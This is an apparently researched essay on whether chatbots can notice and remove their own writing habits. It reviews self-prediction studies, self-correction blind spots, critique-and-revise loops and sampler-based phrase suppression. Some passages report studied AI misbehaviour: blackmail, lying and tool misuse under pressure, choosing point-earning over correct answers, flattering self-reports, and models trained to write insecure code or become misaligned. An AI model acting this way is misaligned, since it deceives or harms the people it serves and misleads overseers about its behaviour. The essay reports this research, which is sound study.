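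Researchers could test the inference on an open-weight model whose habits they have already counted and compared with human writing. They would measure the excess surprise of each habit in the model's replies, then replace the habit with a plain phrase and measure again. The plain phrases should be more surprising to the model. If the researchers then repeat the test with a prompt that bans one habit, that habit should become more surprising, but similar habits the prompt doesn't name should change much less.

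Finding that a model registers low surprise when it writes a habitual phrase wouldn't prove that low surprise causes it to overlook the habit. To test this, the researchers could artificially raise the internal surprise signal as the model writes the phrase, then ask it to mark any phrase in its reply that it would change. They would need to do the same with ordinary phrases, and to try random changes of equal strength. If the model marked whatever phrase they had made surprising and otherwise missed its habits, that would strongly support the causal explanation. If raising the signal made no difference, there would have to be another explanation. Llama's reports about prefills, which bypassed that signal, are a reason to take this outcome seriously.

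## Can a model say in advance what its own habits are?

A chatbot that overlooks a habit while writing might still avoid it if warned beforehand. The baker could try to get that warning from the chatbot itself by asking it to list its habits of style and then write the notice without them. The chatbot would then have to know which habits are its own, which is step two on the earlier list, before there is any draft to examine. If it lists em dashes, "delve" and "not X but Y", that alone wouldn't show that it knows its own habits, because anyone who had read a few articles about AI writing could have given the same answer.

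### When a correct answer counts as self-knowledge

Even an accurate list wouldn't show that the model knows anything about itself in particular. It may know how chatbots tend to write and assume that it writes that way too. Its predictions about itself would show privileged self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than both its predictions about AI assistants in general and an outsider's predictions about it based on the same information.

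Both comparisons work only if behavior differs between models. If every chatbot used a contrast in 8% of its sentences, a general forecast of 8% would be right for each of them, and self-knowledge could not make the forecast more accurate.

Comparing a model with an outside predictor can overturn apparent evidence of introspection, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). In earlier experiments, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal states. But simple classifiers that received only the input text did as well or better, so the models could have worked out the labels from the text.

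Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strict sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, not just outperform an outsider. The baker doesn't need that much, since a stored fact such as "I often write 'less X and more Y'" would be enough for the chatbot to watch for the phrase.

### Predictions about nine kinds of behavior

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made both comparisons for nine kinds of behavior. Seven were demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees, choosing answers that earn points over correct ones, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar acts. The other two were whether an airline service agent breaks company policy and whether it hands the customer over to a person. None concerns style, so the results apply to writing habits only by analogy.

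The study had twelve model entries: six small or mid-size models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without written reasoning. The researchers measured how often each model showed each kind of behavior under different conditions, which were exam subjects in the case of giving up correct answers. They then used fifteen methods to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

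| Information available | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The first and last rows show the average of the other models' answers about themselves. In the middle row, Claude Sonnet 4 read the model's record and predicted its behavior.

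More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself was never the best method. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, so asking about AI agents in general worked about equally well. Averaging other models' answers worked better still, but averaging cancels out some errors, an advantage that a single model's answer doesn't have. A fairer comparison is whether each model's answers match its own behavior better than they match other models' behavior. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

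The best predictor didn't involve asking anyone. The average measured behavior of the other models had a correlation of 0.53 with the behavior of the model in question. Since so much behavior is shared, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much was left for self-knowledge to explain:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation a predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and 0.76 for demographic bias. The bias test is especially useful because it needs only a single reply, whereas a model predicting its behavior as an airline agent has to foresee a long conversation. Even so, with the exact questions, the correlation was 0.26 whether a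 model was asked about itself or about AI agents in general.

The results don't rule out a little self-knowledge. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions still correlated with their own behavior at 0.12 after the researchers controlled for other models' average behavior. Self-knowledge could explain this, but so could a general understanding of the questions that the average didn't capture.

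The three largest models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four kinds of behavior that allowed a comparison, their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The larger models could still be modestly better, and the study didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Asking about "you" made the answers more flattering. For six harmful or undesirable behaviors, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. Models often answered questions about "you" with a policy ("I would not") but estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results. The bias may be weaker for style, since overusing a phrase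 is less embarrassing than blackmail, but models could still give the flattering answer to a question like "Do you write in clichés?"

### Predicting one reply or a general tendency

The best-known evidence for privileged self-knowledge concerns narrower predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own reply to a particular prompt, such as its second word, and trained other models to predict the same features from records of the first model's behavior. In one comparison, the model predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while the other model was correct 31.8% of the time. The advantage didn't extend to tasks involving longer outputs, such as predicting a reply's length, or to predicting sycophancy.

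*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that one model might predict another poorly just because the two differ in training or design. Its tests found no convincing evidence of introspection after accounting for how similar the models were.

Two later studies are more favorable. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models no special training and didn't let them reason in writing. The tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of their own reply, or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But these other models were easier to beat than those in Binder and colleagues' study, which had trained on records of the target model's behavior.

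*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help a second model predict its behavior. They helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. Part of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the first model could read, but models without such reasoning also had an advantage.

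These findings can be right even if models describe their general tendencies poorly. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models using Binder and colleagues' type of training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behavior barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for the other three models were similar.

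In an explanation they haven't tested, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model reading a prompt already computes something about its coming reply, so training only has to connect that information to a prediction. But a tendency across thousands of prompts doesn't appear in any single computation. Habits of style are tendencies of this kind, and they are also harder to know than the behaviors in the study, because calling a phrase overused requires knowing how often people use it as well as how often the model does.

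Training a model directly on its tendencies can also change them. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often they had answered yes to various kinds of questions. The models became better at predicting their own bias toward yes, but the training changed that bias, considerably in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. The models did not broadly improve at predicting the other behaviors. A model can therefore learn an accurate description of its earlier behavior that is out of date once training ends. Training a model on counts of its own phrases might likewise change how often it uses them.

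### Habits that researchers trained in

Models have done much better at describing behavior that researchers deliberately gave them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behavior without describing it. Lindsey recounts that a model that had learned to choose risky lotteries called itself "risk-seeking". Macar and colleagues quote another model, which had learned to write code with security flaws: "The code I write is insecure".

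In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with very small adapters that changed only one layer. The models' answers about themselves matched their training 100% of the time for risky choices and 85% for insecure code. For a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word, they matched 66% or 56% of the time, depending on the word. The internal patterns behind the answers about risk and code were almost unrelated, which suggests that the models had separate pieces of knowledge rather than a general ability to describe themselves.

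Such self-descriptions can also change as the model changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that had become harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after corrective training.

So models can acquire some knowledge of their own tendencies without being told about them. However, the trained behaviors were strong and consistent, and a word or two could describe them. The questions also contained strong hints. One, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", named the trait and offered only two answers. The baker's request for a list of habits contains no such hint, and default habits may come from much weaker pressures, like the slight preference that Juzek and Ward found among human raters. A question more like the one about risk would be "Do you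 write 'less X and more Y' often or rarely?"

### How models describe their own writing

Few studies compare a model's account of its writing with measurements of that writing. The closest is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models rated statements about how they tend to behave, 30 times per statement. Contreras compared these ratings with 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests, using human judgments of a sample and automatic counts for the full set.

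The trait most relevant to style was verbosity, which covered disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help. Models that rated themselves as more verbose also tended to get higher verbosity ratings from people, with a correlation of 0.40, though the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The self-ratings correlated less with counts of words per reply (0.12), disclaimers (0.26) and offers of further help (0.35). Self-rated responsiveness, a trait that includes structuring replies, barely correlated with Markdown use (0.09).

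With only 25 models, these correlations are imprecise. The models also weren't asked to compare themselves with others, so two models that write alike could rate themselves differently just because they use the five-point scale differently. Still, the models rated themselves very consistently, so random variation in their answers can't explain the weak match. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found a similar gap using questionnaires designed for people.

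In one task from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), models estimated how often a given feature, such as a keyword or a certain length, would appear in their replies to a prompt. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a coding problem would use certain built-in functions. It reasoned that one of them, max(), was "the idiomatic and most common choice", but only one of its five solutions used any of them. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, and five solutions are a small sample. Still, the stated reasoning shows how a model can mispredict its own behavior by relying on what is common in general.

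Zeng and colleagues also trained models from three families to answer questions about their own behavior. The models' overall scores improved, but the researchers found no consistent sign that privileged access caused the improvement. The tests covered mathematics, code, safety and fairness, so they don't show whether such training would help a model predict its habits in prose.

Length is the simplest feature to check, and small models predict it poorly. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate the length of their answers beforehand. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and the post-trained models did only slightly better. A probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal state, predicted length much more accurately. *How Much is Left?* (2026) also found that probes could estimate how much of a reply remained.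 On ordinary language, their error was 12% to 43% lower than a purely statistical forecast's. A model may therefore contain information about its reply that its answers don't reveal.

Models can also misjudge length after writing. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that the word counts models gave for their own texts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. A model asked whether its notice contains a contrast could make a similar mistake by answering from the baker's instructions instead of checking the text.

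### Shared habits and peculiar ones

A model may be able to identify the habits it shares with most chatbots from general knowledge about chatbots alone. If nearly all of them overuse "not X but Y", a model that lists that pattern among its own habits will usually be right and can watch for it.

Knowing the common habits of chatbots doesn't help a model predict its own habits where it differs from the rest. Suppose chatbots average six em dashes per 1,000 words, and two models each predict six for themselves. If one actually uses seven, its prediction is nearly right, but if the other uses none, it will try to suppress a habit it doesn't have. The second model may also overlook a habit it does have, such as writing "less X and more Y" far more often than other chatbots, because a list of common AI habits may not include that phrase.

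Graphite's counts showed that such peculiar habits are common. Even words that few readers would notice can distinguish one chatbot from another. Fast Company describes an earlier study in which a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. GPT-4o favored "utilize", DeepSeek "certainly" and Gemini "essentially". Scientific American reports that in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the reverse.

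A model can learn about habits like these from published counts, but only for earlier versions. Desai and colleagues found that the best models can also describe a company's style from finished texts, but that doesn't show they could list the same traits beforehand. For loose requests such as "write less like an AI", the recognition account is therefore more plausible for habits peculiar to one model than for habits that models share. Evidence from other kinds of behavior suggests the same, but nobody has tested this directly by comparing models' forecasts of their own phrases with general and outside forecasts.

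The baker could run a small version of that test. In separate new conversations, she would ask her chatbot to list its own style habits, ask it to list those of AI chatbots in general, and ask another company's chatbot to list the first one's habits. She would then count the listed habits in a few dozen notices her chatbot wrote without special instructions, and in about as many by human shopkeepers. If the chatbot's list about itself matched the counts no better than the other two lists, it would have shown no privileged self-knowledge.

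To write a better notice, she could skip the lists and use the notices themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behavior better after seeing their measured record, and an outsider with the same record predicted it even better. She could therefore give both sets of notices to any capable chatbot and ask which phrases appear more often in the first set. The resulting list could include "less X and more Y" even if the chatbot that wrote the notices would never have named it.

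## Does asking the model to criticize and revise its draft help?

The baker can let her chatbot write the notice, ask it what is wrong with the draft and have it try again, without first listing its habits. This gives the model a chance to review its wording, which it doesn't have while writing. But the critique still has to identify the habit, and the new version has to avoid it.

### The loop

Developers automate this procedure as a loop with four parts.

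1. Draft. The model writes the notice as usual.
2. Critique. The model, or another one, reads the draft and looks for faults.
3. Revision. The model reads the draft and the critique and writes a new version.
4. Stopping rule. The baker or a program either accepts the new version or sends it back for another critique.

The model writes the revision token by token, with the same default tendencies as before. It can therefore repeat a habit it just criticized, or add one that the draft didn't have.

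A model asked to criticize its draft can simply answer "This reads well." *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which is about reducing factual errors, prevents this by demanding exactly three flaws. But if a notice has only one bad sentence, the model must invent two more faults and may spoil good sentences when it revises. Asking the model to quote the words it objects to is safer, because the baker can check them. Asking for reasons as well may improve the model's judgment. When Desai and colleagues did so, GPT-6.1 Sol became over 10 percentage points more accurate at recognizing a person's ideas in AI-written prose.

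The loop also needs a stopping rule, because a model may keep changing a text that has nothing wrong with it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised a prompt. The prompt's length stayed stable, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new, even without evidence that the old version had failed. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) set a limit of three rounds after finding that quality stopped improving at about that point. If a program can count the habit being suppressed, the loop could instead stop once the habit is no more frequent than in human writing.

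### Why a second look could help

Reading a finished draft is a different task from writing one. A model that has begun a contrast is likely to complete it, but when it reads the draft afterward, it only has to judge the contrast. It can also see patterns that build up across the text, such as every paragraph ending on a short, punchy line. The best models are now very good at recognizing AI writing when asked. If they overlook their habits while writing because the habits don't surprise them, explicitly asking them to look for those habits might also help.

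The critique also names the habit. Once the model has quoted "less about rushing and more about good bread" as a needless contrast, it has a specific phrase to avoid, and recent models usually follow specific bans. If the recognition account is right, naming the habit should help a great deal.

But a loop can also help a model that recognizes its habits and has poor control over them, because it gets several attempts. In the earlier example, a 50-sentence text had a 64% chance of containing at least one contrast. If the model writes three such texts independently, the chance that all three contain a contrast is 0.64³, or about 26%, so a reliable critic could find a clean one about 74% of the time. A loop that works is therefore weak evidence for the recognition account. The critiques and revisions are more informative, since they show whether the model missed the habit or found it and then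 repeated it.

### Early results on reasoning

Self-Refine, a method Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, made this loop well known. One model alternates between criticizing and revising its own answer, without additional training. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models without outside feedback could fail to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites both results and concludes that the value of self-correction depends on the setting.

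The failures on reasoning seemed to happen partly because models didn't recognize their errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) cites Tyen and colleagues' finding that models couldn't find reasoning errors but could correct them once they knew where the errors were. This resembles the underlining test suggested for the baker, and the result favors the recognition account. But a reasoning error is very different from a habit of style, because the model has to work out that a step is wrong.

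### The same error in two places

Tsui tested whether models overlook an error because it is in their own reply. Each test used a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one version, the error was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other, the same words were placed at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui did not tell the model to look for mistakes in either version.

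The questions came from three collections: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that other language models had actually produced. The table shows the average share of correct answers from 14 open-weight models, none of which used written reasoning.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
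|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and calculates it separately for each model:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

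Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the user had made the error and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore about 57%, and its average blind spot over the three collections was 41.4%. The 14 open-weight models averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced their blind spot by 89.3% on average.

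Most of these models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors. They could find a fault in someone else's text (step three of the five described earlier) but often left the same fault uncorrected in their own (step four).

However, the two versions differ in more than whose error it is. A model that receives the error from a user starts a new reply, while a model with the error in its own reply has to interrupt itself, often just after what looks like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these influences. A critique loop removes much of the difficulty because the model starts a new turn and is explicitly asked to find faults. The blind spot is therefore a reason to use a loop, but it doesn't show how well the loop works.

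Tsui also compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B in the two versions and found a consistent difference. Shifting the model's state toward the one it has when the error comes from a user raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly changed the state in that direction, so it seems to work differently. Tsui suggests that the model learned from ordinary text that a correction often follows such words.

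### What later training changed

Developers have since trained models specifically to correct themselves. SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning over several attempts. Training models to reason in writing can have a similar effect, because the reasoning often includes false starts and corrections.

Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in training datasets. The typical example had none in datasets for ordinary assistants, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets of text from reasoning models. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot shrank by 76% after Tsui trained it on only 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning datasets. Most of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to correct itself.

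Models that use written reasoning had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off and the error in its own reply, it reached the right answer in only 4.5% of cases. Adding "Wait" after the error raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. The average blind spot of 64.5% is therefore not a sound estimate for the reasoning models people use in late 2026. But those models learned to correct themselves largely on tasks with checkable answers, and it isn't clear that the skill extends to faults of style such as a needless contrast in a shop notice.

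### Were the errors really the model's own?

In the main test, Tsui inserted the errors that the models failed to correct. This was reasonable, because a model's own mistakes may simply reflect a lack of knowledge. But models sometimes treat prefilled text differently from text they wrote, so the measured size of the blind spot depends on the experiment's design.

Tsui therefore also collected real errors that three small models had made on mathematics and factual questions and had left uncorrected. When the same models received these errors in a user's message, they corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of errors. Some of those corrections might have come from having another try at the question. For the large majority of real errors, moving the text from the model's own reply to a user's message made no difference.

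A default habit is always the model's own work, so these lower figures may be a better guide to style than the 64.5%. But they come from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and finding a contrast in a notice doesn't require solving a hard problem.

### A mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026), the blind spot is a consequence of how errors spread through a model's internal states. The theory assumes that the state at each token, hₜ, equals the previous state plus an update:

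hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, earlier text)

A matrix Jₜ describes how a tiny change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices for all the tokens gives a matrix F, which describes how a change at the start affects the final state. The theory depends on the spectral radius of F, written ρ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, every change fades if ρ is below 1, and some changes grow if it is above 1.

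Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that no single step can magnify a change without limit and that F has only one leading eigenvalue. They conclude that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. An error in the model's own text then keeps its influence, so the model continues as if the error were correct. According to a second theorem, a word like "Wait" triggers a correction if its relative effect on the internal state is larger than

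(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The first assumption doesn't fit the models it is meant to describe. In a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, each layer adds to a token's state, but the state for the next token starts from that next token, not from the previous token's final state. The theory also treats the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and a user's error as text, whereas Tsui inserted both as text.

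Petrova and Vejsiu's threshold for "Wait" doesn't work for models that have a blind spot, which are the ones it needs to explain. They report a ρ of 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word should trigger a correction. They acknowledge that the threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, but they illustrate the effect of "Wait" with a ρ of 0.95, where their first theorem rules out a blind spot. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four text models, although their separate figures for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. Tsui's explanation, that ordinary training data contains few examples of self-correction, has much better support.

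### A critic with the same taste

Unlike an arithmetic error, a contrast in the baker's shop notice is a fault only to readers who dislike it. If training on human ratings made the contrast more probable because raters liked it, the model may also have learned to judge it favorably. Its critique might then quote the contrast and praise its rhythm, so the absence of a complaint doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize the construction. The baker could test whether the chatbot recognizes it by asking for a list of the notice's stylistic features, without any judgment of them.

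In a 2024 study of self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to judge the quality of news summaries. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, and the preference rose and fell with this ability.

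This suggests that a model rates a text more highly because it recognizes the text as its own. Labels can also affect the rating. When the researchers told the models who had written each summary but swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference on one of the two news collections. A chatbot might therefore criticize the baker's notice more freely if she doesn't mention that the chatbot wrote it.

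A commenter on Panickssery and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum post suggests a simpler reason for such preferences. A model may judge an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the two, and it is more likely to agree with a copy of itself than with a different model. A critic could therefore approve a contrast in a draft because it would have written the same one, without recognizing the author. In that case, hiding who wrote the text wouldn't help, but using a critic with different habits might.

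In November 2026, Desai and colleagues noted that two models both scored GPT-6.1 Sol's stories above those by Claude Opus 5.5. "Scored" probably refers to detection rather than quality, because the remark comes from a discussion of how accurately models detect AI writing. The researchers take it as a sign that recognizing their own writing had little effect on the models' detection results. It isn't newer evidence of which stories the models liked better.

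A model's taste can affect its revisions as well as its critiques. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that language models made the style of people's personal stories more polished whether the prompt asked them to "improve" the text or just to "rewrite" it. They expanded contractions, varied repeated words and made informal phrases more standard. When asked to preserve the writer's voice, they made smaller changes, but mostly in the same direction. If the baker had written a plain notice herself, a round of revision could add the model's stylistic habits to it.

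### Tests on writing

At least four changes might make a critique loop better at removing habits of style. Running the critique in a fresh conversation hides that the draft is the model's own. A model from another company may judge style differently. The critic can also use a checklist of features to look for, and samples of human writing that show how often people use those features. No study seems to test these changes separately on habits of style.

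*MUSE* (2026), a system for writing stories, comes closest. Simple programs search the Chinese prose for about twenty kinds of overused pattern, including excessive dashes and contrasts that nothing in the story calls for. The system compares the frequency of these patterns with that in a collection of admired literary works. A model then revises the text but keeps instances that serve a purpose. If revision doesn't bring the patterns under control, the system passes the problem on or withholds the story. In one example, revision removed most of the dashes.

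*MUSE* combines a checklist with a human standard, so its results can't show which matters more. Programs identify the model's habits, so the system doesn't test whether the model can find them itself. Its revisions are closer to a test of whether the model can control those habits. The system also checks whether a revision has replaced one habit with another. In one case, the revision reduced vague uses of "it" and removed instances of "they" that had been added, which suggests that an earlier attempt had swapped one vague pronoun for another.

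Revision loops with a separate critic have raised scores, but on measures other than habits of style. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote stories for young children and another edited them. Average quality scores rose with every editor model, though the gains shrank after the second or third round. But only the editor models scored the stories, so the stories may just have come to match what the editor scores highly.

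In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise rejected research papers. The papers improved more when the system followed a reviewer's comments than when it received the same general prompt every time. The reviewer also scored the revisions, but a second AI reviewer agreed that later versions were better in the part of the experiment that started from human reviews. Repeated review and revision resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 in its ideas. Specific criticism seems to help most when the fault has a clear remedy, as many habits of style do.

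Even a perfect critique might not fix a draft. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* examines loops in which a model is told exactly which requirements it missed, including cases where it returns the same text with a requirement still unmet. A model that repeats a contrast after a critic has quoted it has trouble controlling its output.

To measure how much the critique contributes, a study of style would also need a control in which the model rewrites its draft the same number of times without critique. Otherwise an improvement might come from the extra rewrites alone.

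### One notice, two requests

In this invented example, the chatbot's draft is "Sundays are less about rushing and more about good bread. From this week we open at eight, with warm loaves, fresh coffee and a little time to slow down." The baker sends it through two versions of the loop.

| | Vague request | Definition and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Does this sound like AI? If so, fix it. | Quote any phrase that denies or plays down something no reader would have assumed. "This isn't just a new opening day" counts. "On Mill Lane, not Mill Road" doesn't, because people confuse the two. If you find none, answer "none". Otherwise, state the facts plainly. |
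| Critique | It's a little generic. The opening could be warmer. | "Less about rushing and more about good bread." Nobody had suggested that Sundays were about rushing. |
| Revision | Sunday mornings aren't made for hurrying. They're made for good bread. Join us from eight for warm loaves, fresh coffee and a little time to slow down. | From this week we are open on Sundays from eight, with warm loaves, fresh coffee and a little time to slow down. |
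| Second critique | Much warmer. No further changes. | None. |

The request doesn't specify what sounds like AI, so the critique depends on the chatbot's own criteria. The critique misses the contrast in the draft, and the revision makes it more obvious. The chatbot then rates the new version favorably, which ends the revision process.

The detailed request works better partly because the baker has already described the habit and shown how to tell it from useful information. The chatbot only has to find an instance and write a plain sentence. But her definition covers only that habit, so the loop leaves "A little time to slow down" in the notice.

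## Can a habit be removed without the model noticing it?

The baker's detailed request worked partly because she had found the habit herself. Engineers can also find habits without the model's help. A program can list the phrases a model overuses and intervene whenever one appears, or researchers can alter the model to make its habits less likely. If these methods remove the habits, the model doesn't have to recognize them first.

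### Listing habits by counting

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, automated the search. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the frequency of its words and short phrases with their frequency in human writing:

overuse ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

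Counting can reveal habits that nobody has listed, but this program counts only single words and two- or three-word sequences, so it can't discover a construction like "less X and more Y". The researchers wrote search patterns by hand to find "not X but Y", and these would miss "less about rushing and more about good bread".

### Backing up and choosing again

The Antislop sampler uses the list while the model writes.

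1. The model generates text as usual, and the program stores the probabilities at each position.
2. The program checks the new text for listed patterns.
3. When a complete pattern appears, the program goes back to its first token.
4. It lowers that token's probability and picks again from the plausible options.

The new probability depends on the strength of the ban, s, which runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban):

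new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, the ban strength s is 0.2, and a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "mural", 0.0005. The ban cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is still only a twentieth as likely. The sampler ignores options less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it keeps "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt required them.

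A simpler method, the token ban, blocks the first token of each forbidden expression. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", the ban also blocks every other word that begins with that token. With 8,000 patterns on the list, token bans reduced Gemma's writing score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The sampler removed every listed pattern and raised the score slightly. Since a program enforces the removal, the more informative result is that Gemma had acceptable alternatives at so many points.

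GPT-5 gave these scores, mostly for spelling, formatting, coherence and repetition. They should reveal damage to the writing, but they are weak evidence of which version people would rather read. Paech and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that told the model to avoid the patterns, so we don't know how the sampler compares with an instruction.

Boggia tried a cruder approach that doesn't change the model's probabilities. A model wrote six versions of each Italian text, and a program kept the one with the fewest "not X but Y" constructions. The rate fell from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words, although the test used only two prompts per genre.

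### Training the change in

The sampler makes a model much slower, so Paech and colleagues also used it to produce training data. Each time the sampler backs up, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model's raw scores at that one position. If Δ is an alternative's score minus the rejected token's score, the main penalty is

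w × ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)), where w = (m − Δ)/m, kept between 0 and 1

The margin m is normally 2, so w reaches zero and the penalty stops once an alternative's score is 2 points higher than the rejected token's. The alternative is then about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). Two other penalties keep scores close to their original values, but let the scores of tokens in the example move more than those of the rest of the vocabulary.

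In one test, the researchers set the margin so high that the main penalty effectively never stopped. The model then suppressed 98.2% of the banned patterns, which would have looked like a success on its own, but its writing score fell to 19.6 because it had begun repeating single words.

The researchers compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used to train Boggia's unsuccessful adapter, using the same training examples for both. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B.

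| Training | Patterns on the list | Suppression | Writing score | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did much less damage, especially to long stories scored by Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a more cautious DPO setting avoided most of the damage but suppressed only 74.7% of them, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO also worked better on some models than others, suppressing 89.5% of the patterns in Mistral Small but only 66.4% in Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model was so prone to damage that the researchers trained only its final component.

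### What takes the habit's place?

Replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" does little to reduce repetition if the model then names every princess Nadia. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested for this kind of substitution in 44,782 stories by 20 models. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a collection of stories share a name, and separated names that were already common in the model's ordinary stories from those that became common later.

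Fixed lists of forbidden names made the models repeat their usual names less often but repeat new ones more often. The lists also cut the share of names that appear in civil registries by more than half, apparently because the models were inventing names to avoid the banned ones.

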